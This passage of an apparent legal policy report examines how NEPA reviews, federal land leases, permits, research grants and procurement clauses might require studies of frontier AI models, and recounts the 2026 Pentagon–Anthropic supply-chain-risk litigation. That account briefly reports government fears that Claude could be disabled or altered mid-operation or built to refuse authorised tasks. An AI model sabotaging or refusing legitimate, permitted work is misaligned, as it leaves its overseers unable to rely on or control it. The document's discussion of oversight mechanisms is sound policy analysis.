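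The closest case to one about an AI catastrophe is probably *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008). Two people sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, arguing that it might create a black hole that would swallow the world. The United States had put about $531 million into a project costing more than $5 billion, according to Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* (2009). The court dismissed the case partly because the federal share was under 10%. The ruling is therefore more useful for judging how much federal involvement NEPA requires than how likely a disaster must be before a review must consider it.

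The plaintiffs in an AI case would also have to find an agency with power over the danger. The agency that leases out the campus could ask for quieter fans, but it probably could not tell the company to stop training a model that was behaving strangely. Under *Public Citizen*, that lack of authority alone could keep the danger out of the study.

### A statement for a whole technology

The best precedent for a wider study is the D.C. Circuit's *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973). The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was developing the liquid-metal fast breeder reactor, which produces fuel for other reactors as it runs. President Nixon wanted a successful demonstration by 1980, and Congress was providing over $100 million a year, according to Quimbee's summary of the case. The AEC thought NEPA required environmental impact statements only for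 particular facilities, and in 1972 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia agreed that it could wait to write one until it was ready to build a demonstration plant.

The appeals court reversed and ordered a statement on the cumulative effects of the overall programme, separate from the statements on individual test projects. The court said that an agency does not have to foresee the unforeseeable, but cannot avoid a statement just because the work involves some forecasting. It considered how soon the technology was likely to reach the market, how much people already knew about its effects, whether the programme was closing off alternatives and how severe the effects would be. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973) called the decision a landmark because it applied NEPA to the earliest phases of a programme.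 Three years later, in Kleppe v. Sierra Club, the Supreme Court limited the decision by ruling that courts may not use a balancing test like this one to demand a statement before an agency has made a proposal.

The argument worked for the breeder reactor because the government was running the programme. The AEC planned it, paid for much of it and meant to bring the technology into commercial use. The expected harms, such as radioactive waste, were plainly physical. Until Congress split the two jobs in 1974, the AEC both promoted and licensed reactors. It could therefore have acted on the findings in its own research and when private companies later applied to build plants. This makes the case easier to reconcile with *Public Citizen* than one might expect from its age.

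A federal AI programme would need most of these features. An agency would have to propose a definite programme, pay for a large part of it and choose its technical direction, with the aim of putting the technology into wide use. Some authority over the systems that companies built afterwards would also help a great deal. The loans and grants for data centres under Executive Order 14318 are large enough, but the government would not be choosing the technical direction, since it would be helping companies build what they had already decided to build.

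Even a federal action that perfectly matched the one in the breeder case would lead to a study of electricity, water, mining and discarded chips. The breeder case required a broader and earlier study, but it did not change what counts as environmental. Ten years later, *Metropolitan Edison* tied the term to the physical world.

A more generous reading has some support. NEPA's text refers to meeting the needs of present and future generations, and Congress told agencies to follow the law "to the fullest extent possible", as *NEPA Without CEQ* (2026) recounts. Dougherty (1983) argued that the law's history gives human health the highest priority. But the Supreme Court considered NEPA's broad goals in *Metropolitan Edison* and held that Congress had chosen to pursue them by protecting the physical environment. Dougherty did not think the result in that case could be seriously faulted.

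### Why a study of the model needs its own mandate

NEPA is a poor basis for reviewing a model's dangers because few agencies both have authority over the model and make decisions about it that change the physical environment. A federal agency that trained its own model to run chemical plants might be an exception. Reviewing what an ordinary private frontier model can do requires a separate legal mandate.

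An agency could still choose to add a chapter on misuse to its study of a data centre, since *Seven County* leaves agencies free to study more than NEPA requires. But if the agency then refused the permit because of that chapter, the company could sue, arguing that the permitting statute did not let the agency consider misuse. The agency would also have to fit the chapter within the study's page limit, and it might have no staff who know how to test a model.

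Most proposals for AI impact statements avoid the problem by borrowing NEPA's method and choosing a different trigger. Selbst's *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2017) proposed "algorithmic impact statements" for police departments that want to use predictive software. The departments would compare the available systems, including their discriminatory effects, and take public comments. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), by Reisman, Schultz, Crawford and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research group, extended a similar idea to public agencies in general, with disclosure before an agency acquires a system. In both proposals the trigger is a public body's decision to use the software, so software sold only to private customers would not be reviewed.

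Two other proposals would cover private companies directly, without requiring a permit, grant or lease, but each would need a new law. *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution* (Froomkin 2015) proposes that anyone planning mass surveillance in or through public spaces publish an impact notice first, so the surveillance itself would be the trigger. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill first introduced in 2019, would have the Federal Trade Commission require assessments from companies above a certain size that use automated systems for important decisions about people.

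## Using federal land, permits, computing and research money

The federal government already gives private builders and researchers land, permits, computing time and money, and any of these could come with a duty to study a model. As a landlord or funder, an agency can set terms that it would have no power to impose as a regulator. But frontier developers need very little of what agencies offer.

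### Federal sites for AI data centres

The Energy Department has made the most progress at two former uranium enrichment plants. At Portsmouth in Ohio, SB Energy, part of the SoftBank group, is leasing federal land for a 10-gigawatt AI data centre. The company and federal officials broke ground on a 189-acre first phase in March 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026). At Paducah in Kentucky, the department chose the investment firm Brookfield to build and run a 1.8-gigawatt campus. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment, which includes 2 gigawatts of new gas-fired power, at more than $100 billion. As a rule of thumb, one gigawatt can supply about 750,000 homes, according to ABC News'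 *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026).

Other sites are less advanced. In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River in South Carolina. NNSA (2026) said this was not a final award. The department has turned down proposals for Oak Ridge in Tennessee for now so that it can finish the Portsmouth and Paducah leases (Hellbender Press, *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, 2026). It has also offered land at Idaho National Laboratory, where it expected projects to be viable without direct government funding (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*, 2025).

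The Army leases land under a separate law. In March 2026 it chose the investment firm Carlyle for 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas and the data centre company CyrusOne for 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, subject to negotiation, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). Carlyle has since leased the Fort Bliss land, according to In These Times' *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom*. In November the Army offered 25-year leases on nine more bases, with proposals due by 18 January 2027. It will reject any plan for a data centre without a power plant, according to Cook's *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (2026). The Air Force has sought developers for eight bases, but most of the newer military projects had no formal contract when 李 described them in *以土地换算力* ("Land for computing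 power").

### What the leases have triggered so far

A lease can bring a whole campus under NEPA, but the Energy Department has so far excluded the leases themselves from further review. In November 2025 it excluded the lease of 189 acres at Portsmouth as a "property transfer" (U.S. Department of Energy, *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form*, 2025). In May 2026 it excluded about 785 acres at Paducah on the same ground, and the data centre will occupy leased land of that size. The Paducah form (U.S. Department of Energy, *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form*, 2026) does not mention AI or data centres, although the department had asked for data centre proposals there six months earlier.

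Under the department's long-standing wording, this exclusion applies only if the foreseeable uses of the land would not significantly change its environmental effects. A 1.8-gigawatt campus with its own gas plants seems very unlikely to qualify. The best defence of using the exclusion is that the projects come in stages. At Portsmouth, the tenant must first assess the site and work out what permits and designs it needs, according to another U.S. Department of Energy *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form* (2026). The department could therefore still review the construction later.

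The department has done something similar elsewhere at Paducah. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Lease of Real Property (Leasing Parcel A)* (2026) excluded a lease of about 100 acres. The department's *DOE/EA-2327* (2026) then assessed the site preparation that General Matter, a uranium enrichment company, plans on that land, and found no significant impact. A study after the lease is better than none, but by then the department has already promised the land. Some Paducah residents want an independent assessment of the data centre and the nuclear projects together because "nobody's doing it", as one told a reporter, according to News From The States.

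### What a landlord could ask for

None of these studies would examine a model, but a lease could require a study that did. The Army's leasing law, section 2667 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, lets it set terms it considers good for national defence or the public interest. That could plausibly support a clause requiring a study of a model's hacking skills before anyone trains it on the base. The Army already asks for more than rent, since it will receive part of each data centre's computing power, according to The Washington Times (2026). Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026) explains that the government may also keep inspection rights on federal land.

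The Energy Department may find such a clause harder to defend. The U.S. Department of Energy (2025) said in its request for Oak Ridge proposals that the lease was intended only for the use of federal land.

A bigger obstacle is that the tenants (SB Energy, Brookfield, Carlyle and CyrusOne) finance and build data centres, while the companies that train frontier models would be their customers. The lease would therefore have to require the tenant to impose the duty on every customer above some threshold. The government would also need to include this clause before signing, because it could not normally add one to a 25-year lease without the tenant's agreement.

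### Permits that an AI site may need

Fewer sites now need a wetlands permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), the Supreme Court limited the Clean Water Act to wetlands with a continuous surface connection to relatively permanent waters, so a company can fill many isolated wetlands without a permit from the Corps.

A large AI site is more likely to need an air pollution permit for its gas turbines and backup generators, but that permit cannot trigger NEPA review because Congress said in a 1974 law that no action under the Clean Air Act counts as a major federal action. State or local officials usually issue these permits anyway. In July 2025, for example, the county health department in Memphis approved 15 turbines for xAI's Colossus data centre. Congress also exempted most of the Environmental Protection Agency's decisions under the Clean Water Act from NEPA review,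 and states issue most permits for discharging wastewater.

Some federal approvals still require review. A new interstate gas pipeline needs a certificate from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, and a project that will harm a protected species may need a wildlife permit. The agency would study the pipeline or the habitat, not the AI model.

Nuclear licences get much closer scrutiny. The NRC has traditionally written a full impact statement before licensing a new power reactor. AI companies want nuclear power, and the Savannah River plan would start with gas and move to nuclear later. But it is usually the power company that needs the licence. The reactor in *Metropolitan Edison* closed in 2019, and in 2024 its owner, Constellation, announced that it would restart the reactor and sell the electricity to Microsoft for 20 years. If the NRC refuses to allow the restart, which it can do,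 Microsoft can buy power from another company.

The Energy Department can also authorise some reactors itself, and in February 2026 it created a categorical exclusion for advanced reactors. An executive order in May 2025 had told it to create such exclusions, and it did so under new procedures that don't require a traditional rulemaking, according to the National Law Review. Groups representing people who live near nuclear plants objected in NIRS's *Comments re DOE categorical exclusion for advanced nuclear reactors* (2026). If the exclusion stands, a reactor built on department land to power an AI campus might get no detailed environmental study.

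### Public computers

The Energy Department owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, mainly serves the nuclear weapons programme. Scientists compete for time on Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne. Companies can apply too, and usually pay nothing for the time if they publish their results. The department could easily add a safety review, because it already decides who may use the machines, and for what, before any work starts.

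Developers of the most advanced AI don't depend on these computers, however. The Frontier supercomputer has about 38,000 graphics processors of a 2021 design, and many research projects share it. By 2025 xAI had about 200,000 newer processors in Memphis for its own use.

The National AI Research Resource is even less suitable as a basis for reviewing frontier training. The National Science Foundation started it as a pilot in January 2024 to give academics and students access to computers, data and models. Companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic contribute to it, so the programme depends on them more than they depend on it. In 2023 a federal task force estimated that the full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years, and the investment planned for Paducah is nearly 40 times that amount.

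President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to connect the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data and to train AI models for research. The following month, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to take part. The department could require a review of any model it trains itself, since it would control the work. But the companies can develop their main commercial models without the Mission's computers, so a condition on using those computers would not apply to those models.

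That could change if the government and companies start sharing larger machines. In October 2025 the department announced Solstice, a computer with 100,000 Nvidia processors planned for Argonne. Private companies would share the investment and use the machine. If a developer wanted to train a frontier model on such a machine, the department would have a real decision to make before training began.

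### How grant conditions work

A recipient that accepts a grant also accepts its terms. If it breaks them, the agency can withhold payments, end the grant or bar the recipient from future awards. A term could require a study of each model the project plans to train, and the agency could release the money for training only after reading the study.

Because the Constitution gives Congress the power to spend, an agency can add a condition to a grant only if a statute contains that condition or leaves the agency enough discretion to add it. LawAI therefore expects new grant conditions to come mostly from legislation, though it sees plausible arguments for presidential action in some circumstances. Presidents have much more freedom over purchasing contracts. The Supreme Court has required Congress to state grant conditions clearly, at least when the recipients are states, so that the states know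 what they are accepting.

The executive branch can still change the standard terms. In an August 2025 executive order, the president directed political appointees to review grants and the White House budget office to make them easier to cancel. In 2026 the administration proposed a rule on federal financial assistance. A proposed rule does not bind recipients, and even a final rule could not give an agency spending powers that Congress had withheld.

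Recipients of federal money also have constitutional rights. *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) concerned a law that funded private groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad. Recipients could not use the money to promote legalising prostitution, and most also had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several groups objected to the second condition because it could damage their work with prostitutes and limit what they said at privately funded events. The Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to two, holding that Congress could decide what its programme would pay for but could not use the grant to control a recipient's speech outside the programme. The second condition did so because a group that had adopted the policy to get the money could hardly contradict it in its other work.

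Suppose an AI developer accepts $5 million to reduce errors in medical advice. The government can demand test results for the model in that project, but it almost certainly cannot make the developer endorse an official view of AI risk in everything it publishes. It is harder to judge whether the government could require the developer to study all its other models, because the 2013 decision was about speech and training a model looks more like conduct. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court let Congress withhold money from entire universities if their law schools kept military recruiters out, partly because it saw the rule as regulating conduct. But if the developer also had to publish its studies, or wait for approval before releasing a model's weights, it could argue that the condition restricted speech outside the programme. Nobody knows how courts would treat model weights in such a case.

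### The recombinant DNA precedent

The best precedent for extending a grant condition beyond the funded project comes from genetic engineering. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, creating what is called recombinant DNA. Some feared this work might produce dangerous microbes, and in 1974 leading researchers asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. After a conference at Asilomar in California the next year, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. They prohibited the riskiest experiments and any deliberate release of engineered organisms, and set laboratory precautions for other experiments. NIH also wrote an environmental impact statement on the guidelines, but didn't finish it until October 1977, more than a year after they took effect.

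NIH made the guidelines a condition of funding and came to apply them to whole institutions. A university that takes any NIH money for recombinant DNA research must follow them in all its recombinant DNA research, including work that a drug company pays for, and must have a biosafety committee to review experiments. If it breaks the rules, NIH can stop funding the project or the university's other recombinant DNA work, or can insist on approving that work in advance. The 2013 speech decision does not obviously threaten this arrangement, since the guidelines mostly govern how people run a laboratory.

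Private firms without NIH money had no legal duty to follow the guidelines. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978, some of which would have covered these firms, but none became law. Many firms complied anyway, and in 1980 NIH set up a formal procedure for companies to submit projects voluntarily while protecting their trade secrets. The firms had good reason to cooperate, since voluntary compliance weakened the case for legislation and many of their scientists came from university laboratories where the rules were already routine. Some cities, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, had made the guidelines compulsory for everyone.

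From 1978, NIH's director could make exceptions to its ban on releases. In 1983 the director let University of California scientists spray plants with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage, and an activist group sued under NEPA. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit held that NIH had not properly assessed the risks. In particular, NIH had asserted, with little analysis, that few of the bacteria would travel and survive. The court kept the experiment on hold until NIH completed an adequate environmental assessment, but did not order a full impact statement. It lifted a lower court's order that had stopped NIH from approving other releases, but told NIH to consider whether the whole programme needed an impact statement.

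A company called Advanced Genetic Sciences wanted to release similar bacteria on strawberries. It had voluntarily submitted its plan to NIH, whose permission it did not legally need. It did need a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency, which regulated the bacteria as a pesticide. In 1986 the agency suspended the permit and fined the company for injecting the bacteria into trees on its roof without authorisation. Both the company and the university ran their field tests in 1987.

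The rule covering a whole institution is the part of this history that would transfer best to AI. It could work for universities, which rely heavily on federal research money, but it would be much weaker for frontier developers. In 1976 universities with NIH money did much of the leading work on recombinant DNA, whereas private companies now train most frontier models and could easily return a research grant.

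### Why the chip factory subsidies are a warning

Large subsidies can persuade companies to accept far-reaching conditions. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to encourage chip manufacturing in the United States. Recipients, including Intel, TSMC and Samsung, had to agree not to expand most advanced chip production in China for ten years, a condition that went well beyond the factories the money would pay for. Congress had written that condition into the statute, so the companies could not easily argue that the Commerce Department had invented it.

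Commerce treated its awards to chipmakers as federal actions subject to environmental review under NEPA. Chipmakers and their supporters in Congress worried that the reviews would cause delays, and in October 2024 President Biden signed the Building Chips in America Act, which exempted many of the awards. An award qualified if construction began by the end of 2024, if the aid was a loan or loan guarantee, or if any other aid came to no more than 10% of the project's cost. A company could receive a $2 billion grant towards a $20 billion factory without a NEPA review of the grant, even if Commerce had negotiated the terms closely. Permits for the factory could still lead to a review.

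After only about two years, Congress decided with bipartisan support that many of these factories were too urgent to review. Supporters of AI make a similar argument about competition with China. A condition on AI subsidies might therefore last only until it delayed a large project.

### Whether a developer can do without them

The table applies the six tests to a review of the model itself.

| Test | Federal lease | Site or reactor permit | Public computing | Research grant |
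|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Tenants, and AI developers if the lease extends to customers | Builders and power companies | Mostly academic users | Recipients, possibly whole institutions |
| When? | Before construction, or before each training run if the lease requires it | Before construction or operation | Before a run | Before funded work, or at later payments |
| Can the agency refuse? | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes, within the statute |
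| What may it ask? | Potentially a lot, depending on the leasing law | Little about the model | Questions relevant to the programme | Questions the statute permits, with limits on controlling speech |
| How can a developer avoid it? | Use private land | Change the site or power source | Use private computers | Decline the money |
| Who can enforce it? | The agency, under the lease | The agency, with lawsuits over NEPA studies | The laboratory, by ending access | The agency, by withholding money |

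Federal land is probably the hardest of these to give up. The old enrichment plants have power lines, water and space. A developer short of electricity might accept a study lasting a few weeks to start a year earlier, but it would be less likely to accept a clause that let an official block training for months. The developers with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to build elsewhere, so the review could end up covering the more careful ones.

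A less direct use of research money would be harder to avoid. In April 2024 the White House published a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, and federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that followed it. The condition applied to the researchers, but it put pressure on suppliers that took no federal money. President Trump ordered a revision of the framework in May 2025. A similar rule for AI could forbid grant recipients to use federal money on models whose developers had not published an advance study. LawAI discusses a broader version, in which recipients could not contract at all with companies that ignored the conditions, and calls it novel and aggressive but likely to survive in court.

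Federal money pays for slightly more than half of US university research, so such a rule would affect many customers. A developer could avoid the rule only by losing some of those customers' business. It might accept that loss if universities brought in much less revenue than its corporate customers and the study could delay a release.

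## Using government purchasing of AI

The government deals directly with frontier developers when it buys their models. An agency can choose what to buy, from whom and on what terms, and presidents have often used that freedom to change company practices well beyond the goods being sold. A contract could therefore require a developer to study a model before an agency pays for it. This requirement is easy to defend for the model the government is buying, but it becomes harder to defend and more expensive for the developer when it extends to the company's other models.

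### From a presidential order to a contract clause

An agency that wants a study of one product can ask for it in the specification. A rule for all agencies usually starts with the president, who can set purchasing policy under the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, known as the Procurement Act. The act is meant to give the government an "economical and efficient" purchasing system. Officials turn the president's order into a standard clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal contracts. Contracting officers then add the clause to new contracts, and can add it to an existing contract if the company agrees.

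LawAI cites as an example the clauses that require sellers of refrigerators and air conditioners to report on ozone-depleting chemicals. It suggests that an AI clause could set rules for safe development and bar contractors from publishing any sufficiently advanced model until a review had found it safe. This would amount to a licensing system for contractors.

As with a grant, a company that skipped the study could lose its payment, the contract or, after notice and a chance to respond, its eligibility for future contracts. Lying would be riskier, because under the False Claims Act a company that knowingly deceives the government to get paid can owe three times the government's loss. An employee who knows about the deception can sue on the government's behalf, so a safety researcher might be able to bring a case if the company hid a bad test result.

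The clause would also have to cover developers that sell through other companies. The Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) has used models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, through partner companies' platforms since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A duty that bound only the partner would not apply to Anthropic, so the partner would have to include the same duty in its subcontract with Anthropic.

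In Anthropic's 2026 court challenge to its exclusion from Pentagon contracts, government lawyers said one of the exclusion orders applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor. A contractor could still write military software with Claude under a general licence, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A review clause that defined subcontractors the same way would also miss that use.

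### The model for sale and the rest of the company

The Pentagon already tests the models it buys. Before it approves a new Claude model for its systems, the department and outside cloud companies evaluate the model's security and behaviour. Anthropic responds to their questions but doesn't run or supervise the tests. An agency could add tests of a model's hacking or biological skills to this evaluation without much extra delay.

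The military uses Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that has different safeguards from the commercial models. Studying Claude Gov might reveal a lot about the commercial models, but it would not test their safeguards or delay their release. The study would also happen after training and would not cover any stronger model that Anthropic kept for its own research.

To cover those models, the clause would have to apply to the company and not just the product. Employment rules for federal contractors provide a precedent. An executive order in force from 1965 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025 prohibited most large federal contractors from discriminating against any of their workers, including those who did no work for the government.

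Suppose an agency wants to buy a model for $50 million. A modest contract clause would require a study of that model before delivery. A broader clause would require a study before the company trained any frontier model. The strictest would forbid the company to release any frontier model to anyone until an official had approved it. These clauses would not be equally likely to survive a court challenge.

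### How far the Procurement Act stretches

The most generous ruling for presidents is *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). To slow inflation, President Carter set voluntary limits on wages and prices, then denied contracts above $5 million to companies that did not follow them. Unions sued, but the full D.C. Circuit upheld the order. It found a close enough link to economy and efficiency because companies that held down their wages and prices would probably charge the government less over time. The link was sufficient even though the limits covered a contractor's entire business and agencies would sometimes have to reject the cheapest bid. The court added that it was not giving presidents unlimited authority.

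In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the same court struck down an order by President Clinton that barred contracts above $100,000 with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. Federal labour law lets employers permanently replace strikers, and the court held that the president could not use contracts to take that right away. It saw the order as regulation because the order set labour policy for thousands of companies.

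Reich is less of a threat to an AI clause than it may appear, because no federal statute gives developers a right to train or release models without review. Congress could create a conflict with a federal statute, for example by passing an AI law that required only a short safety report. A president who then demanded much more from contractors would be closer to Clinton's position in Reich.

The vaccine cases are the larger problem. In 2021 President Biden required federal contractors, who employ about a fifth of the US workforce, to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19. The theory was that healthy workers miss fewer days and so deliver better value. In *Georgia v. President* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit held that the Procurement Act probably did not authorise the requirement. It accepted that agencies could set conditions suited to particular projects, but wanted clear permission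 from Congress for a health rule covering nearly all contractors.

The Sixth Circuit objected on different grounds in *Kentucky v. Biden*. In January 2022, it refused to lift a lower court's block on the requirement, reasoning that the act concerns the efficiency of the government's own buying, not that of its contractors' workforces. Another panel upheld the block a year later. Biden withdrew the requirement in May 2023, before the Supreme Court ruled on the act's limits.

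Federal appeals courts later split over whether the president could require a $15 minimum wage for contractors' workers. The Tenth Circuit accepted the wage rule in 2024. A Ninth Circuit panel rejected it that November, holding that the act's statement of purpose did not itself give the president power. Three months later the Fifth Circuit upheld the rule, although it had ruled against the vaccine requirement.

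LawAI thought in 2024 that courts would probably uphold an order putting safety conditions into all AI-related federal contracts. It noted that the usual test, a "reasonably close nexus" to the act's purpose, is lenient. Its prediction still looks right everywhere for the modest clause. A buyer has an obvious interest in knowing whether the model it buys leaks secrets or writes insecure code, and the Eleventh Circuit said agencies could impose conditions on individual purchases.

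Whether the broader clause would survive a challenge depends more on which court hears the case. In the D.C. Circuit, government lawyers could cite Kahn to argue that a developer that loses control of one model may be unable to deliver another, or may leave agencies with an expensive attack to clean up. In the Sixth Circuit, the developer could respond that studying all its models improves its own operations rather than the government's purchasing. The Ninth Circuit's wage decision would help a developer suing in California.

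The strictest clause would probably fail in most courts, because the government would in effect be licensing products for the public, with only a loose connection to what it was buying. LawAI does not think existing powers can support a full licensing system, so its prediction about contract conditions is best read as support for a duty to study and test the models the government buys, and as weaker support the further that duty extends to other models.

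### What the purchasing rules of 2025 and 2026 require

None of the main federal AI purchasing rules requires a developer to study a frontier model's dangers before training or general release.

The closest thing to a NEPA-style review is an April 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget. Before an agency uses AI as a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, it must test the system and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose, data, likely effects and costs, and someone in the agency who did not develop the system must review the assessment. But these requirements apply to the agency and cover only one use of the system. If the Department of Veterans Affairs wanted a model to help decide benefit claims, it would study errors in those decisions and would have no reason to ask whether the same model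 could design a pathogen. The memorandum also exempts national security systems.

A companion memorandum on purchasing directs agencies to avoid depending on a single vendor and to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission. In July 2025 President Trump also required the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. In December 2025 the budget office told agencies to ask sellers for documents such as a model card, a summary of how a model was trained and tested that the developer may already have written. Still, the neutrality requirement is a useful precedent for a review clause, because a president ordered a condition on the content of AI models and officials turned it into contract terms within months.

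The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, went further in a clause it proposed in March 2026. Under the proposal, the government could use a vendor's AI for any lawful purpose, and the system could not refuse a request because of the vendor's policies. Vendors would also have to offer American AI systems. The clause would give agencies more control over a model but little more information about its risks.

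The defence policy law of December 2025 directed the Pentagon to write security requirements for AI contractors, covering dangers such as tampering and theft. Those requirements could affect how a developer protects a model's weights, but they don't cover whether the developer should have trained the model. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" terms in every contract to buy AI services. That order set off the largest dispute so far over the government's power as a buyer of AI.

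### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for the Pentagon's work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions and could not see directly how the military used Claude.

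That autumn the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The department wanted Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

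On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept, or the department would label it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with any agency. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude. Anthropic refused publicly on the 26th. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

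Within days, GSA suspended access to Claude, the Treasury stopped using it, and the National Nuclear Security Administration told teams to pause agency-funded work involving Anthropic's models. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the action against it.

The formal designation, dated 3 March, relied on two statutes. A 2010 law lets the defence secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that any person might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. The next day, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei wrote that "we are very close here" on a contract.

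Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the statutes send challenges to different courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the president's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under the 2010 law. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. The judges gave more weight to the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict than to what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints the order.

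Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. The government no longer defended that claim, because Anthropic had shown without contradiction that it could not access or change a model once the military had deployed it. The government's remaining argument was that officials could not trust Anthropic to supply an honest model in the first place. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what the 2010 law allowed.

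Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Its opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) traces the decision to Anthropic's refusal to relax its contractual prohibitions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered necessary and authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

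The majority did not think the 2018 law required bad intent, because it took "deny" to mean declining to allow something and "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling it. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had been concerned with deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it can enforce contract limits that the department finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, makes the same objection in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

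On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business.

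### Where buying turns into regulation

Even Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another AI supplier. Courts give the government more freedom to respond to a company's speech as a buyer, for instance by ending a contract, than as a regulator. Lin held that the measures against Anthropic went beyond buying because they banned it from all federal work and told private companies not to deal with it, even on business unrelated to the military. The 2010 law did not authorise that boycott.

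LawAI has raised the idea of forbidding contractors to deal with developers that ignore safety conditions. A president could do this through an ordinary contract clause, with notice and a chance to object, and so avoid much of what went wrong in the Anthropic case. Even then, a clause limited to models that contractors use on government work would be much safer than one covering all their business. Officials would also have to apply the clause in the same way whether or not a developer had criticised them.

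The 2018 law, as the D.C. Circuit reads it, is a poor fit for the more forceful approach of threatening to label any developer that refuses a review. The law concerns the risk that someone will interfere with a product, and a developer that declines to study a model before training it has not interfered with anything. The case for labeling a developer would be stronger if it refused to let the Pentagon test a model it was about to deliver, since hidden changes would then be harder to find.

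The Pentagon used its buying power to remove a developer's safety restrictions, and a president who wanted more caution could use the same power to add some. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical product. The concern is reasonable. Requiring a study of the model would avoid some of that uncertainty, because it would tell commanders more about the model without giving the company a say in operations. But a condition set by an executive order or a secretary's memo may not outlast the people who wrote it.

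### What a $200 million contract can buy

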